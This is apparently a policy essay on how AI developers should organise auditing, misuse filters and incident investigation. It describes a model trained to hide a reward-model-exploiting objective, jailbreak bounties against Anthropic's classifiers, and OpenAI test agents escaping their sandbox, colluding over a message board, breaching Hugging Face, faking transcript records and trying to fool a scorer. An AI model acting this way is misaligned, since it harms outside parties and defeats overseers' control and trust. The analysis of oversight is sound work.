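Anthropic tested how much access to a model a separate team needs. In Marks and colleagues' *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), one group gave a model a bad objective and other groups tried to find it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the automated graders used in training, even when users would dislike the result. The first group trained the model on documents describing invented biases of these graders, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, then trained it to exploit some of those biases. They also trained it not to reveal the objective.

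Four teams then looked for anything worrying in the model, without knowing how it had been trained. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they searched the data, probed the model's behaviour and examined its internal workings. The fourth could only question the model and read its answers, as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

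All four teams were separate from the people who had trained the model, so separation can't explain the difference. Differences in access probably do, although one failure is weak evidence. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* notes that auditors vary in skill and can't replay a game once they know the answer, so the fourth team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The experiment may also overstate how well the other three teams would find a real flaw, which might not come with documents in the training data that describe it.

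Even so, the result supports having auditors report to someone outside the training team's management while giving them access to the team's files. A developer that gives an independent auditor only the finished model puts the auditor in the fourth team's position. The auditor will also need the trainers' help, because a training set can contain millions of documents and someone has to explain where they came from.

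### Would the product come first?

The main objection to embedding is that product needs will determine what alignment researchers study. After Leike resigned in 2024, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for "harmony of safety and capabilities". According to Kahn, their approach would put much more emphasis on testing models in development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. Goldman (2024) wrote that the Superalignment team's work went into OpenAI's broader research efforts. According to Tech Brew, when The New Yorker later asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The representative may not have known whom to call, but a company can easily lose track of a subject that has no team of its own.

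Customers notice hallucinations and sycophancy, so a product team has its own reasons to fix them. But a method for controlling a model that doesn't exist yet won't increase sales this year, so a researcher who wants to spend a month developing such a method will find it hard to justify to a manager whose next model is due in three weeks.

The product can also affect what counts as success. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that significantly reduced a model's performance in maths, general knowledge or following instructions, however much safer it made the model, and this ruled out some of the human ideas. The rule is reasonable, since few people would use a safe model that can't do the work. But it prevents researchers from asking whether a small loss in maths would be worth a large gain in honesty. In a product team, someone responsible for sales may have the final say on that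 question.

None of this makes a separate department the better home for most alignment research. Product and safety interests often coincide, as in reducing hallucinations. OpenAI's Superalignment team had the long-term agenda that critics of embedding want, but not the compute to carry it out. A developer could embed most of its alignment researchers and reserve compute for a smaller group whose work isn't tied to a product. The reserve should be a fixed number of chip-hours each quarter, and someone outside research management should report whether the group received them. If OpenAI had made its promise to Superalignment in those terms, Leike could have shown within a few months that the company was falling behind on it.

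## Should misuse safeguards be built inside product engineering?

Misuse safeguards run while customers use the product, so they have to be fast and stop dangerous users without blocking harmless ones. Engineers learn how to build such safeguards mostly by working on the product, which is a strong reason to have product teams build them. But those teams also have to cut costs and attract users, so someone outside them should make a few of the decisions about safeguards.

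### Four layers

Developers combine several safeguards because each one sometimes fails. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes the common ones, including training a model to refuse certain requests by showing it examples of what to decline or rewarding it for declining. To do this well, developers have to know which alarming questions are ordinary. A nurse may ask how much of a drug is lethal so that she can stay well below that dose. The Forum warns that overcorrecting produces models that decline legitimate medical questions. Staff who read customer complaints will probably be the first to notice these refusals.

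Classifiers are additional models that check what a user writes and what the main model answers, and block whatever looks dangerous. Each check takes time and computing power. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that surveys such filters, reports that OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose what its slower Safety Reasoner should examine, and sometimes runs the slow check in the background so users don't have to wait. A background check may finish only after the user has read the answer. Whether the delay or the late warning is worse depends on the product, since a two-second pause is noticeable in a chat but not when a company processes documents overnight.

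Account monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations. Developers may respond by blocking an answer, ending a session, asking a person to review the account or, in severe cases, telling the police. Developers need to know what normal traffic looks like, because a burst of questions about poisons might come from a toxicology class the week before an exam. An account might also belong to a company whose app has 50,000 users, and banning it because of one user would cut off all of them. Human reviewers handle ambiguous cases better than software does, but they are slow, and users may not want strangers reading their chats.

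Tiered access gives vetted users a version of the model with fewer restrictions. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of medical researchers who need to discuss dangerous pathogens to develop vaccines. OpenAI used the same approach for the cyber abilities of Astra, the model it rated Critical. The engineers have to understand different types of customers. For example, a government laboratory doing classified work may not allow the developer to monitor it, so some other protection would be needed. But a salesperson who stands to gain from a large contract should not decide whether the customer passes vetting.

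### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published enough about one of its filters to show how engineers trade protection against cost and false refusals. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the product needed a filter that was affordable, let users see an answer as the model wrote it, and rarely blocked harmless questions.

The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filter should allow and forbid. They had a language model generate examples of both, and used these to train one classifier for users' inputs and another for the model's outputs. The output classifier updated its score with every token, a word or piece of a word, and stopped the answer if the score passed a cutoff. This meant users didn't have to wait for the complete answer before they could start reading.

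Anthropic's summary *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early prototype withstood two months of attacks but refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run. An improved version cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals, about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant.

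In January 2026, Anthropic described a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first had one classifier read each answer together with the question, which made the filter harder to fool but took 50% more compute. They then put a classifier that needed less compute in front, which passed on only about 10% of the traffic for closer examination.

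For the final version, they replaced the cheap classifier with a probe. A probe is a simple formula that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes anyway while writing an answer. On one open model, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier examines the exchange too, and the system combines their scores:

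final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which concerns similar filters for Google's models, traces the idea of a first check that uses little compute to a 2001 method for finding objects in images. The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested.

| Design | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious flaws found per million attack attempts | Ordinary queries refused |
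|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Its refusal rate is 87% lower than the original system's 0.38% from 2025, but only about a third lower than that of the older system in the table.

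Out of a million queries, the probe sends about 55,000 for a second check, and the system refuses about 500. If the probe blocked everything it flagged, all 55,000 queries would be refused. Even a refusal after the second check is poor grounds for banning a user. If ten of the million queries came from people planning serious harm and the filter caught all ten, the other 490 refusals would still be mistakes.

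The design without a probe would refuse only about 360 queries, but it uses eight times as much compute, so Anthropic's engineers accepted the probe design's 140 extra refusals. Making that choice well requires knowing how customers react to a wrongful refusal and what else the company could do with the chips, and a safety department that never saw the product's traffic would mostly have to guess.

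The engineers also need to be involved while the model is being developed. A probe reads the activations of one model, so engineers generally have to retrain it for each new version. If they first hear about a model the week before launch, they may have to ship it with a hastily trained probe or a filter that uses more compute.

The software around the classifier matters too. During the two months of attacks on the prototype classifier, one participant seemed to have defeated it completely. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier had correctly flagged the content, but a fault in the surrounding software had let some more text through. A team that tested only the classifier would have missed this fault.

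### Who sets the limit on harm?

In several of these comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set each cutoff so that the filter would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats, and then measured how many attacks got through. This is a sensible way to compare designs because it holds the annoyance to users constant. But a developer that set its product's cutoff this way would be limiting the annoyance and accepting whatever harm resulted.

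Someone who is not responsible for revenue should also set a limit on the harm. Suppose the engineers can build a filter that lets through 4% of attacks and refuses one harmless query in 2,000, or a stricter one that lets through 1% and refuses one in 200. The stricter filter would refuse ten times as many harmless queries. That may be worthwhile if a successful attack could help someone make a nerve agent, but probably not if it would only produce a rude poem. The engineers are the best people to estimate the drawbacks of each filter, but they can't work out how much risk of death is acceptable from their knowledge of the product.

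Whoever sets the limit also needs to control the definition of a failure. Cunningham and colleagues scored answers on a checklist written by a language model, and counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least half as well as an unguarded model's answer. In a 2025 public demonstration, four participants got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most or all questions in a dangerous subject, and that another was a borderline case.

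I see no reason to suspect bad faith there, since Anthropic applied its contest guidelines, published the disputed cases and paid all four participants. But a company that wanted a clean record could get one by narrowing its definition of a failure. That would be harder if someone outside the product team controlled the definition.

### What outside attackers found

Engineers who attack their own filter tend to try the attacks they had in mind when they built it. Finding a new one shortly before launch also makes more work for them. Developers therefore run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws.

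In Anthropic's first bounty, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the prototype, for prizes of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak. The public demonstration drew 339 people, who spent about 3,700 hours on it, and one of them succeeded near the end of the week. Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack, because participants got immediate automated feedback on whether an answer was good enough and the company didn't repair the filter during the week.

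The 2026 system had about 1,700 hours of attacks in roughly 198,000 attempts. The attackers found one serious flaw and no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest result of the four designs, but a single flaw is very little evidence. If the final system were only as robust as the two-classifier design before it, one would expect about 1.74 flaws in that many attempts. Assuming that flaws turn up at random, the chance of finding one or none would then be:

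e^(−1.74) × (1 + 1.74) ≈ 0.48

So a system with no improvement would do this well about half the time. The result is still impressive because it shows that Anthropic made the filter much cheaper without an obvious loss of protection.

Who attacks a safeguard can matter more than how many hours they spend. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-classifier design, but experts working outside the bounty did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Anthropic would have been overconfident in that version if it had relied on the bounty alone.

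Government testers have also attacked these filters. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organization FAR.AI for testing versions of the system, but don't report what each found. All the authors work at Anthropic, so readers have to rely on the company's own account of how well the filter resisted attack.

Independent testers still need the version of the model that customers will use, with its surrounding software, and some help from the engineers who built it. In a good division of the work, the testers would choose the attacks and the engineers would make the repairs. The testers would then check the repairs and send their findings to whoever set the limit on harm.

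### When safety competes with engagement

A developer gains almost nothing from a customer who wants to build a chemical weapon, so a weapons filter conflicts with the company's commercial interests only through its cost and the harmless users it turns away. With everyday harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, the behaviour that hurts some users may also keep them coming back.

Several American states allege that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety in this way. In June 2026, Florida became the first to sue. Its attorney general alleged that the company had suppressed internal safety warnings, according to the Associated Press's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026). Eight more states sued on 14 October. They allege that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, violence and delusions, and that OpenAI deceived the public about its safety.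 Bernard and Hendrix explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the states also cite the chatbot's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users to increase engagement.

Arizona's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company made ChatGPT "uniquely sycophantic" to maximize the time people spend on it, and that its tendency to agree with users overrides its safety guardrails (Fox 10 Phoenix, *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*). Texas and Oregon have also sued, with Oregon seeking $2 billion (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns*).

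These are claims by one side in recent lawsuits. The eight October complaints share the same lawyers and contain long identical passages, so the number of states adds less weight than it would if they had been written independently.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT and pointed to its parental controls and break reminders, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* reports that OpenAI also worked with more than 170 mental health experts in late 2025 and uses software to guess which accounts belong to minors. In the statements these outlets quote, OpenAI describes its protections but doesn't address the claim that it designed ChatGPT to maximize engagement.

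The conflict can arise without anyone intending harm. Suppose a product team adds a break reminder that appears after 40 minutes, and one in ten long conversations ends when it appears. The team is trying to increase the time people spend in the app, so the reminder looks like a fault. An engineer delays it to 90 minutes, usage recovers, and the team keeps the change without checking whether the users who needed the break are worse off.

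Everyday harms are also hard to find with a bug bounty. A participant can attack a weapons filter and know within an afternoon whether she has succeeded, but she can't learn that quickly what three months of constant agreement does to a lonely teenager. The best evidence is in the usage records, which the product team controls, so an independent reviewer would need access to them. User satisfaction is a poor substitute for those records, as OpenAI learned when people liked its flattering GPT-4o update.

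Everyday harms can warrant independent review even though each is smaller than a catastrophe and the company can usually reverse a bad design. A suicide is irreversible, and ChatGPT has about 800 million weekly users, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. A design that seriously harmed one user in 100,000 would harm 8,000 people. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI doesn't bring these harms before its Safety Advisory Group, so the safeguards that conflict most directly with growth fall outside the company's most formal internal review.

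Product engineers still need to be able to act quickly. If a filter update starts blocking every question about cleaning products outside working hours, the engineer on call should be able to restore the last approved version at once. She should also be free to adjust the filter within the agreed limit on harm. But if a team wants to exceed that limit, or to weaken a safeguard because it is slowing growth, somebody with no growth target should decide. That person could sit in a central safety group with engineers in each product team, much as BP planned after Deepwater Horizon. The break reminder would need the same protection, so the change from 40 minutes to 90 would go to the central group before it reached users.

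## Who should investigate when something goes wrong?

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI worked out that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. The attack had ended a week earlier. Shutting the agents down required engineers who knew OpenAI's systems well. But somebody else should investigate why nobody shut them down earlier, because that means questioning decisions that those engineers and their managers made.

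### Four tasks

Incident review consists of containing the failure, establishing the facts, finding the causes and checking that the company has made the repairs it promised.

Suppose an agent in a training run starts deleting files on a customer's server at two in the morning. To contain it, someone has to know which of forty running jobs the agent belongs to and what else will break if that job stops. The engineer on call may already know this, whereas an outsider could spend hours finding out whom to ask.

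Insiders also have the records and know how to read them. The logs use internal names, some logs disappear after 30 days, and only a person who works with them daily will notice that an hour of entries is missing. But insiders can leave out an embarrassing record, so they should copy everything before anyone decides what is relevant.

Teams have more trouble investigating the causes of their own incidents. Suppose an agent escapes during a test. An engineer on the team may find within a day that it got out through a flaw in the network. But another agent may have escaped the same way in the spring, and her manager may have continued the tests because a launch was due. If the manager approves the report, it will probably describe the flaw at length and leave out the launch date. Someone who works for neither the engineer nor the manager can ask about the launch more easily, but will still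 need the engineer to explain the logs.

Checking the repairs requires the same independence as investigating the incident, because a manager who promised to isolate the network by September has a reason to count a half-finished job as done.

### Why crash investigators left the regulator

The United States has a similar division of labour in aviation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation. The department also contained the FAA, which certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control, so an honest crash report could embarrass another agency in the same department. In the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, Congress took the NTSB out of the department, reasoning that an agency could not investigate properly unless it was totally separate from other agencies. The president nominates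 the board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party.

Making investigators independent does not guarantee that anyone acts on their findings. In June 1972, a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Ontario. The NTSB identified the fault and recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor, but it had no power to require them. The FAA did have that power, but it let the manufacturer deal with the door under an informal agreement. In March 1974, the same kind of door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

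The National Transportation Safety Board can't enforce its recommendations, but the transportation secretary must respond to them within 90 days. The board publishes its opinion of the responses, so anyone can see which problems haven't been fixed.

The NTSB looks for the probable cause of an accident and leaves liability to the courts. By law, nobody can use the board's report on the cause as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. This separation probably makes witnesses more willing to talk, and it also leads to better explanations. Suppose a mechanic fits the wrong bolt. Finding the mechanic is enough for investigators who want someone to blame, but those looking for the cause also have to ask why the right and wrong bolts looked alike and were kept in neighbouring drawers, since another mechanic could make the same mistake.

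The board also relies on insiders, inviting experts from the manufacturer and the airline to help its staff examine the wreckage. These experts may propose conclusions, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members decide on the cause. Lawyers and insurers may not take part. Critics worry that a manufacturer's experts can steer the fact-finding. The board accepts this risk because few other people know the aircraft as well.

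A similar body for AI might never learn that some incidents had happened, a problem the NTSB rarely has. People hear about an airliner crash within hours, and investigators can usually collect the wreckage. But an AI developer's agents can break out of a test and leave traces only in the developer's own logs.

### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI ran its own investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In July it promised that outside advisers would take part and that the board's Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review, as Fortune (2026) reported. According to OpenAI, the security firm CrowdStrike helped check the findings as an expert assisting the company's outside lawyers. American companies often arrange investigations this way to try to keep the work confidential if someone sues, although OpenAI does not give that as its reason.

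OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August 2026, describes in detail what happened. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had meant to cut them off from the internet. The agents left messages for each other in a shared service for downloading software, got onto the internet on 8 July, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards.

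OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced a monitoring alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using such a board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic knocked out the software service, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

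Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on warning signs weeks before the breach. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also says that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know about the message board in early July or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

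The containment shows why this task belongs to insiders. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents. In the first hours of 20 July, they disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. But they did not find and shut down the last running version of the model family until 29 July.

OpenAI was also late to contact Hugging Face, doing so on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. By then, Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and published a warning on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

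OpenAI's report explains the software flaws over many pages but says much less about why people let the tests continue. It doesn't say what the on-call staff knew on 27 June, why they thought the run could go on, or whether anybody was waiting for the test results. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Outsiders need to know the staff's reasoning, though not their names, because a company can patch every flaw in the report and still make the same decision again.

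OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But in June an alert reached the people on call, and they let the run continue. OpenAI's newer 30-minute rule addresses that failure more directly than an earlier alert would, because it makes a pause the default. Someone who didn't design the rule should check whether staff follow it when a pause would ruin a week of experiments.

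### Six days at OpenAI's offices

OpenAI also let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. They published their findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on the same day as OpenAI published its own. They took no payment and did not see the company's report beforehand.

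They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the message board, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack peaked, over 90% joined quickly. In their written reasoning, the agents often recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group.

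The two reports differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that the agents thought Hugging Face might hold models, data or solutions relevant to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the permitted way, and ExploitGym estimates that this is true of 30–40% of its targets. The motive matters because a developer may only need to secure the answers better if an agent steals one, but if hundreds of agents cooperate to deceive the grader, it also has to ask what its training taught them.

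The outside investigators' understanding of the incident depended heavily on which records OpenAI chose to share. OpenAI planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, or records of what individual agents did and wrote, which it had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. Nobody could tell from this sample how many agents had used the message board but stayed out of the attack. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for six days in all, and eventually gave them 1,196 transcripts selected because the agents had used the board, some of which overlapped with the earlier set. Wijk and colleagues significantly revised their report after each return visit.

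They also tested whether the final set was complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and trying to trace who wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. But many transcripts had small gaps, and in about 7% an agent had faked part of the record of its own actions. The fakes they found were small experiments and easy to spot, so they might have missed more careful ones.

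METR has described the access that a thorough investigation would need, according to The Decoder. At OpenAI, the investigators had some of it.

| What METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
| Complete records of the agents' activity | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
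| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed questions |
| Retraining without some of the data, for the deepest inquiries | Outside the agreed questions |

OpenAI said that its own researchers could no longer use the research model either. It had stopped running the model on 25 July as a safety measure, so nobody could reproduce the behaviour.

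### When AI agents read the evidence

The investigators could not have read the transcripts themselves, because many contained millions of tokens. Even if the average were only one million, or about 750,000 words, reading 1,300 of them would take one person more than 30 years at 250 words a minute and 2,000 hours a year. Wijk and colleagues therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators spot-checked what they could.

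All of these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues caught it making mistakes. They also noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may have been too charitable. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

A model from another company would have had less in common with the agents it was judging, but OpenAI would have had to give confidential transcripts to a competitor. Checking random samples by hand also helps. If 5% of the agents' factual claims were wrong, a person who carefully checked 60 random claims would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). These checks would have been slow at OpenAI, because a single message often made no sense without many pages of context.

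### What OpenAI left out of the investigation

The agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions, including which models had taken part, what the agents had done and how they had reasoned. Six resembled questions METR had earlier proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the seventh, about whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how well the safeguards had worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs.

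So the outsiders mostly checked facts and the agents' reasoning, and they needed insiders' help to do it. They had no say in the decisions of OpenAI's staff or in the repairs, where independence matters most. A company that chooses the questions for its own investigators will easily end up with this division, even if it sincerely wants to learn about its models.

OpenAI also set the formal period of the investigation, which ran from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the evidence came from 7 July onwards. These dates excluded the message boards of May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) complained in a letter to OpenAI that it had dictated the terms of the audit. Representative Casar's office objected to "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher, told Fortune (2026) that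 a genuinely independent investigation was impossible on such terms.

The critics are right that the review could not settle whether OpenAI had been careless, but it was still useful. METR itself thinks narrow early investigations can get basic facts to the public sooner, and this one took less than a month from agreement to publication. OpenAI could remove confidential information, and it asked for changes in emphasis and tone as well as corrections. But it let the investigators describe these terms, and they stated that nothing important to their conclusions was missing apart from redactions they had marked. Readers can therefore judge how much the report leaves open.

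In late August, two other outsiders searched the open web for signs of unauthorized AI agents. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found two months of activity on a public German wiki, according to TNW. Neither report had mentioned this activity. About half the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI. This evidence is circumstantial, since anyone can choose such a name, but Fortune treated the episode as one that OpenAI had apparently decided not to disclose.

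On 4 August, state attorneys general (2026) had already demanded OpenAI's records of any earlier incident in which its models had entered a computer system without permission. Those records would show whether OpenAI had repeatedly accepted the same risk, even though a single attack can look like an isolated event.

### Staff who talk to investigators

Outside investigators depend on employees who can explain the records. Tomek Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. OpenAI dismissed him and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October.

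According to Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In their letter, the researchers say he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

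OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. In a 9 October statement, which Financial Express reproduced, its research leaders said they had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They added that the company generally keeps employment matters private. Outsiders can't tell which account is right because OpenAI has not published its evidence.

Wang thinks the remaining staff will also avoid working closely with outside groups, though nobody has measured such an effect. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi notes that OpenAI's employees have not commented on the dismissals, but ordinary discretion would explain their silence as well as fear would. Still, an engineer whom METR questions next year will know that METR's last main contact lost his job, and won't know which of his remarks, if any, led to it, so she may answer only what the investigators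 ask.

Aviation has a system that encourages people to volunteer more information. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood similar approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The FAA then set up a programme for reporting near misses. Pilots might hesitate to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976 and removes the names. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation generally escapes an FAA penalty, but this protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

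An AI developer could adopt the same distinction. The person who advised on 27 June that the ExploitGym run could continue can best explain why this seemed reasonable, and should be able to do so without risking her job. Somebody who secretly switched off a monitor to meet a deadline should not get that protection. OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, but its managers decide what good faith means. Staff would have more reason to trust OpenAI's promise if it wrote down what they may tell investigators, and let someone outside the management under investigation decide whether to discipline anyone who helped investigators.

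California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, offers limited protection to staff who report problems. It bars developers from punishing staff who manage serious risks if they report a grave danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection does not cover reports to METR, because it is a private nonprofit.

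### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that this was the first state lawsuit over cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack entirely foreseeable and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

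Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. He accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by refusing to give details about the full set of incidents. He says it sent little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He wants a court to order safer testing and make the company give up any profits from its allegedly risky practices.

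OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working constructively with Bonta's office, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

No court has tested Bonta's claims, and at least one doesn't match OpenAI's published account. He writes that OpenAI has said it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. But OpenAI's technical report says that its monitoring tool raised the alarm on 19 July and that the company contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials the next day. If the report is right, OpenAI's monitoring failed to prevent the attack but eventually found the agents.

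The figure of 80 is also hard to interpret without knowing what counted as losing control or how many tests OpenAI ran. One agent opening a forbidden web page might count the same as 700 agents attacking a company. A developer that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that rarely checks. If the public judges developers by the raw number, developers will have a reason to monitor less.

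METR and Redwood could see only what OpenAI agreed to show them, whereas the lawsuit lets Attorney General Bonta ask a judge to compel the rest. But he is trying to prove violations, so anything OpenAI tells him may become evidence against it, and its lawyers will want to tell him as little as they can. The NTSB can also compel evidence, but cooperating with it is less risky because its conclusions can't be used in damages suits, a protection Bonta can't promise.

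### What developers must report

Developers decide for themselves when to reveal many incidents. Reuters reports that OpenAI and other companies have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework, promising to lean towards transparency even when unsure whether an incident is significant.

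Anthropic made a disclosure on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had breached three real organizations during cybersecurity evaluations that the company had set up wrongly. The evaluations went back to April. Both companies' models had reached real targets from tests meant to be safe, and neither company promptly told the public about the earliest signs. The similarity supports Pusateri's point that the problem isn't unique to OpenAI, but it doesn't excuse either company's delay.

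California's act requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert the authorities within 24 hours. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, but no injuries have been reported from the Hugging Face attack. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring could also count, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The faked transcripts might fit that description, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer, not people, and lawyers could dispute whether a scorer is part of a developer's monitoring.

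Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A 2025 code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, sets specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It is unclear how far these duties extend to a research model that its developer never put on the market.

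The deadlines also depend on when a developer discovers an incident. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and told the public the next day, well within either deadline. A five-day deadline counted from 27 June, when responders first traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym, would have expired on 2 July, nine days before the break-in. But the activity in June had not yet harmed an outsider, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it. A rule that also covered near misses would have required a report, but officials would then receive many more reports, most of them trivial, and would need enough technical staff to recognize the important ones.

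## Can outside evaluators work inside a developer and stay independent?

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer and can use its internal systems to evaluate models, but an outside body employs her, so the developer can't promote her or cut her salary. If this works, she is like the assessor in the earlier calculation who had good evidence and no deadline.

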